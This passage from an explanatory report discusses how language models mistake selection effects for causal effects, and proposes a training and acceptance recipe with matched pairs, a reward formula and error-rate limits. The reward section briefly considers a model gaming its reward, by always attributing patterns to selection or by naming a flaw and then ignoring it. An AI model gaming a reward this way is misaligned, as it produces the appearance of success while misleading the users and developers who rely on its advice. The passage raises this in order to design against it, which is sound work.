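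The 41 correct worlds are weaker evidence than they appear, because every effect in training was positive too. A model could score well by always predicting a rise. On problems adapted from CLadder, Xun found evidence of this tendency, as the models predicted a rise for 96% of the negative effects. Xun then retrained them on worlds with both positive and negative effects. In worlds like those in its training, the model that saw only intervention records now predicted 0.74 of the true effect on average, so it could infer the direction from the evidence. The model that saw both kinds of record learned almost nothing about the effects. The tendency to predict a rise on the CLadder problems remained.

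The main models are tiny, with about 26 million parameters, and they read strings of symbols, not ordinary language. Xun also trained versions with 930 million parameters. The version trained on both kinds of record still reversed the effect in more worlds than the version trained only on interventions (14 of 44, compared with 3 of 50). But the interventions-only version was right in only 14 of 50 worlds and gave almost flat answers in 33, so the larger models had learned less about the effects. The results also concern a hidden common cause, not a selection condition, and no one has shown that leading chat models behave the same way.

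Developers can easily check a larger model for the same problem when a user has both a trial result and ordinary records. They can compare the model's advice when the prompt includes both with its advice when the prompt includes only the trial. If the advice changes direction, that doesn't prove the model made a mistake, because the records might reveal a real flaw in the trial. But if the model can't identify such a flaw, the records have probably distorted its advice.

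### A proposed recipe for training and acceptance

The recipe below is a proposal. It combines parts of the methods above, but no known study has tested the whole.

1. **Simulate both versions.** For the clinic, one program would have check-ups before the drug and a drug that lowers recovery from 70% to 60%. The other would have check-ups afterwards and a drug that raises recovery from 40% to 50%, with attendance producing the misleading 60% and 70%. Both give the user the same figures, and running each program without its filter shows what the drug really does.
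2. **Write matched pairs that change only the clause.** Half the requests should support a sound causal claim. The effects should be helpful in some sound requests and harmful in others, so that the model doesn't acquire a habit like the one in Xun's models. Some clauses about later events should be harmless, such as one that picks patients by birth month for a survey after treatment. Otherwise the model could learn that every later filter is a problem.
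3. **Have people check the answer key without seeing any model's answers.** Reinforcement learning will teach a mistake in the key as readily as a correct answer.
4. **Hold out whole subjects and wordings.** Both halves of a pair must be on the same side of the split, along with every other story about that subject. If "among those who replied" appears in training, some of the test requests should express the same condition differently. It is also worth keeping one kind of selection, such as people dropping out of a course, entirely for the test.
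5. **Train on reasoning first, then on results.** A small set of worked solutions can show the model how to include the selection condition in its causal graph. Reinforcement learning can follow, with a reward for each pair:

   reward = 0.8 × (both halves right) + 0.2 × (format right)

A model that always attributed the pattern to selection would earn 0.2 per pair. If each half earned its own reward, the same model would average 0.6. "Right" should cover both the explanation and the recommendation, so the model can't earn the reward by naming a flaw and then ignoring it. If the model rarely gets both halves right at first, training should begin with easier pairs, because Lu's smallest model stopped reasoning when its reasoning seldom succeeded.
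6. **The two errors need separate scores.** The confusion rate is the share of requests with a misleading pattern in which the model treats the pattern as an effect. The over-correction rate is the share of sound requests in which it dismisses the effect as selection. Refusals and other mistakes need their own counts.

The acceptance test should use only held-out pairs, and the grader should check more than whether the model calls an effect positive or negative, because Zhang and colleagues found that the stated direction was a poor guide to whether an analysis was correct. A much lower score on new subjects would suggest that the model remembered facts about the training subjects, and a much lower score on new wordings of the clause would suggest that it learned particular phrases. The test should also include the requests without hints, requests for a decision, and second edits that leave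 the answer unchanged, all described earlier.

Evaluators should also compare the trained model with the original model given a form like Sun's, which takes much less effort to try than training. If the original model does as well with the form on held-out pairs, training may not be worth the effort. The comparison should include ordinary tasks to check that the trained model hasn't lost other abilities. In Chen's study, GRPO training left average scores on three mathematics tests almost unchanged.

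Before running the test, the developer should set a limit for each error rate, based on the harm that error could do. If the model reads a selection condition as a cause in 12 of 400 misleading requests, its error rate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, so a developer who wants to be confident that the rate is below 5% would need fewer errors or a larger test. The same applies to over-correction. If either rate is above its limit, the model fails, even if its average accuracy has improved.
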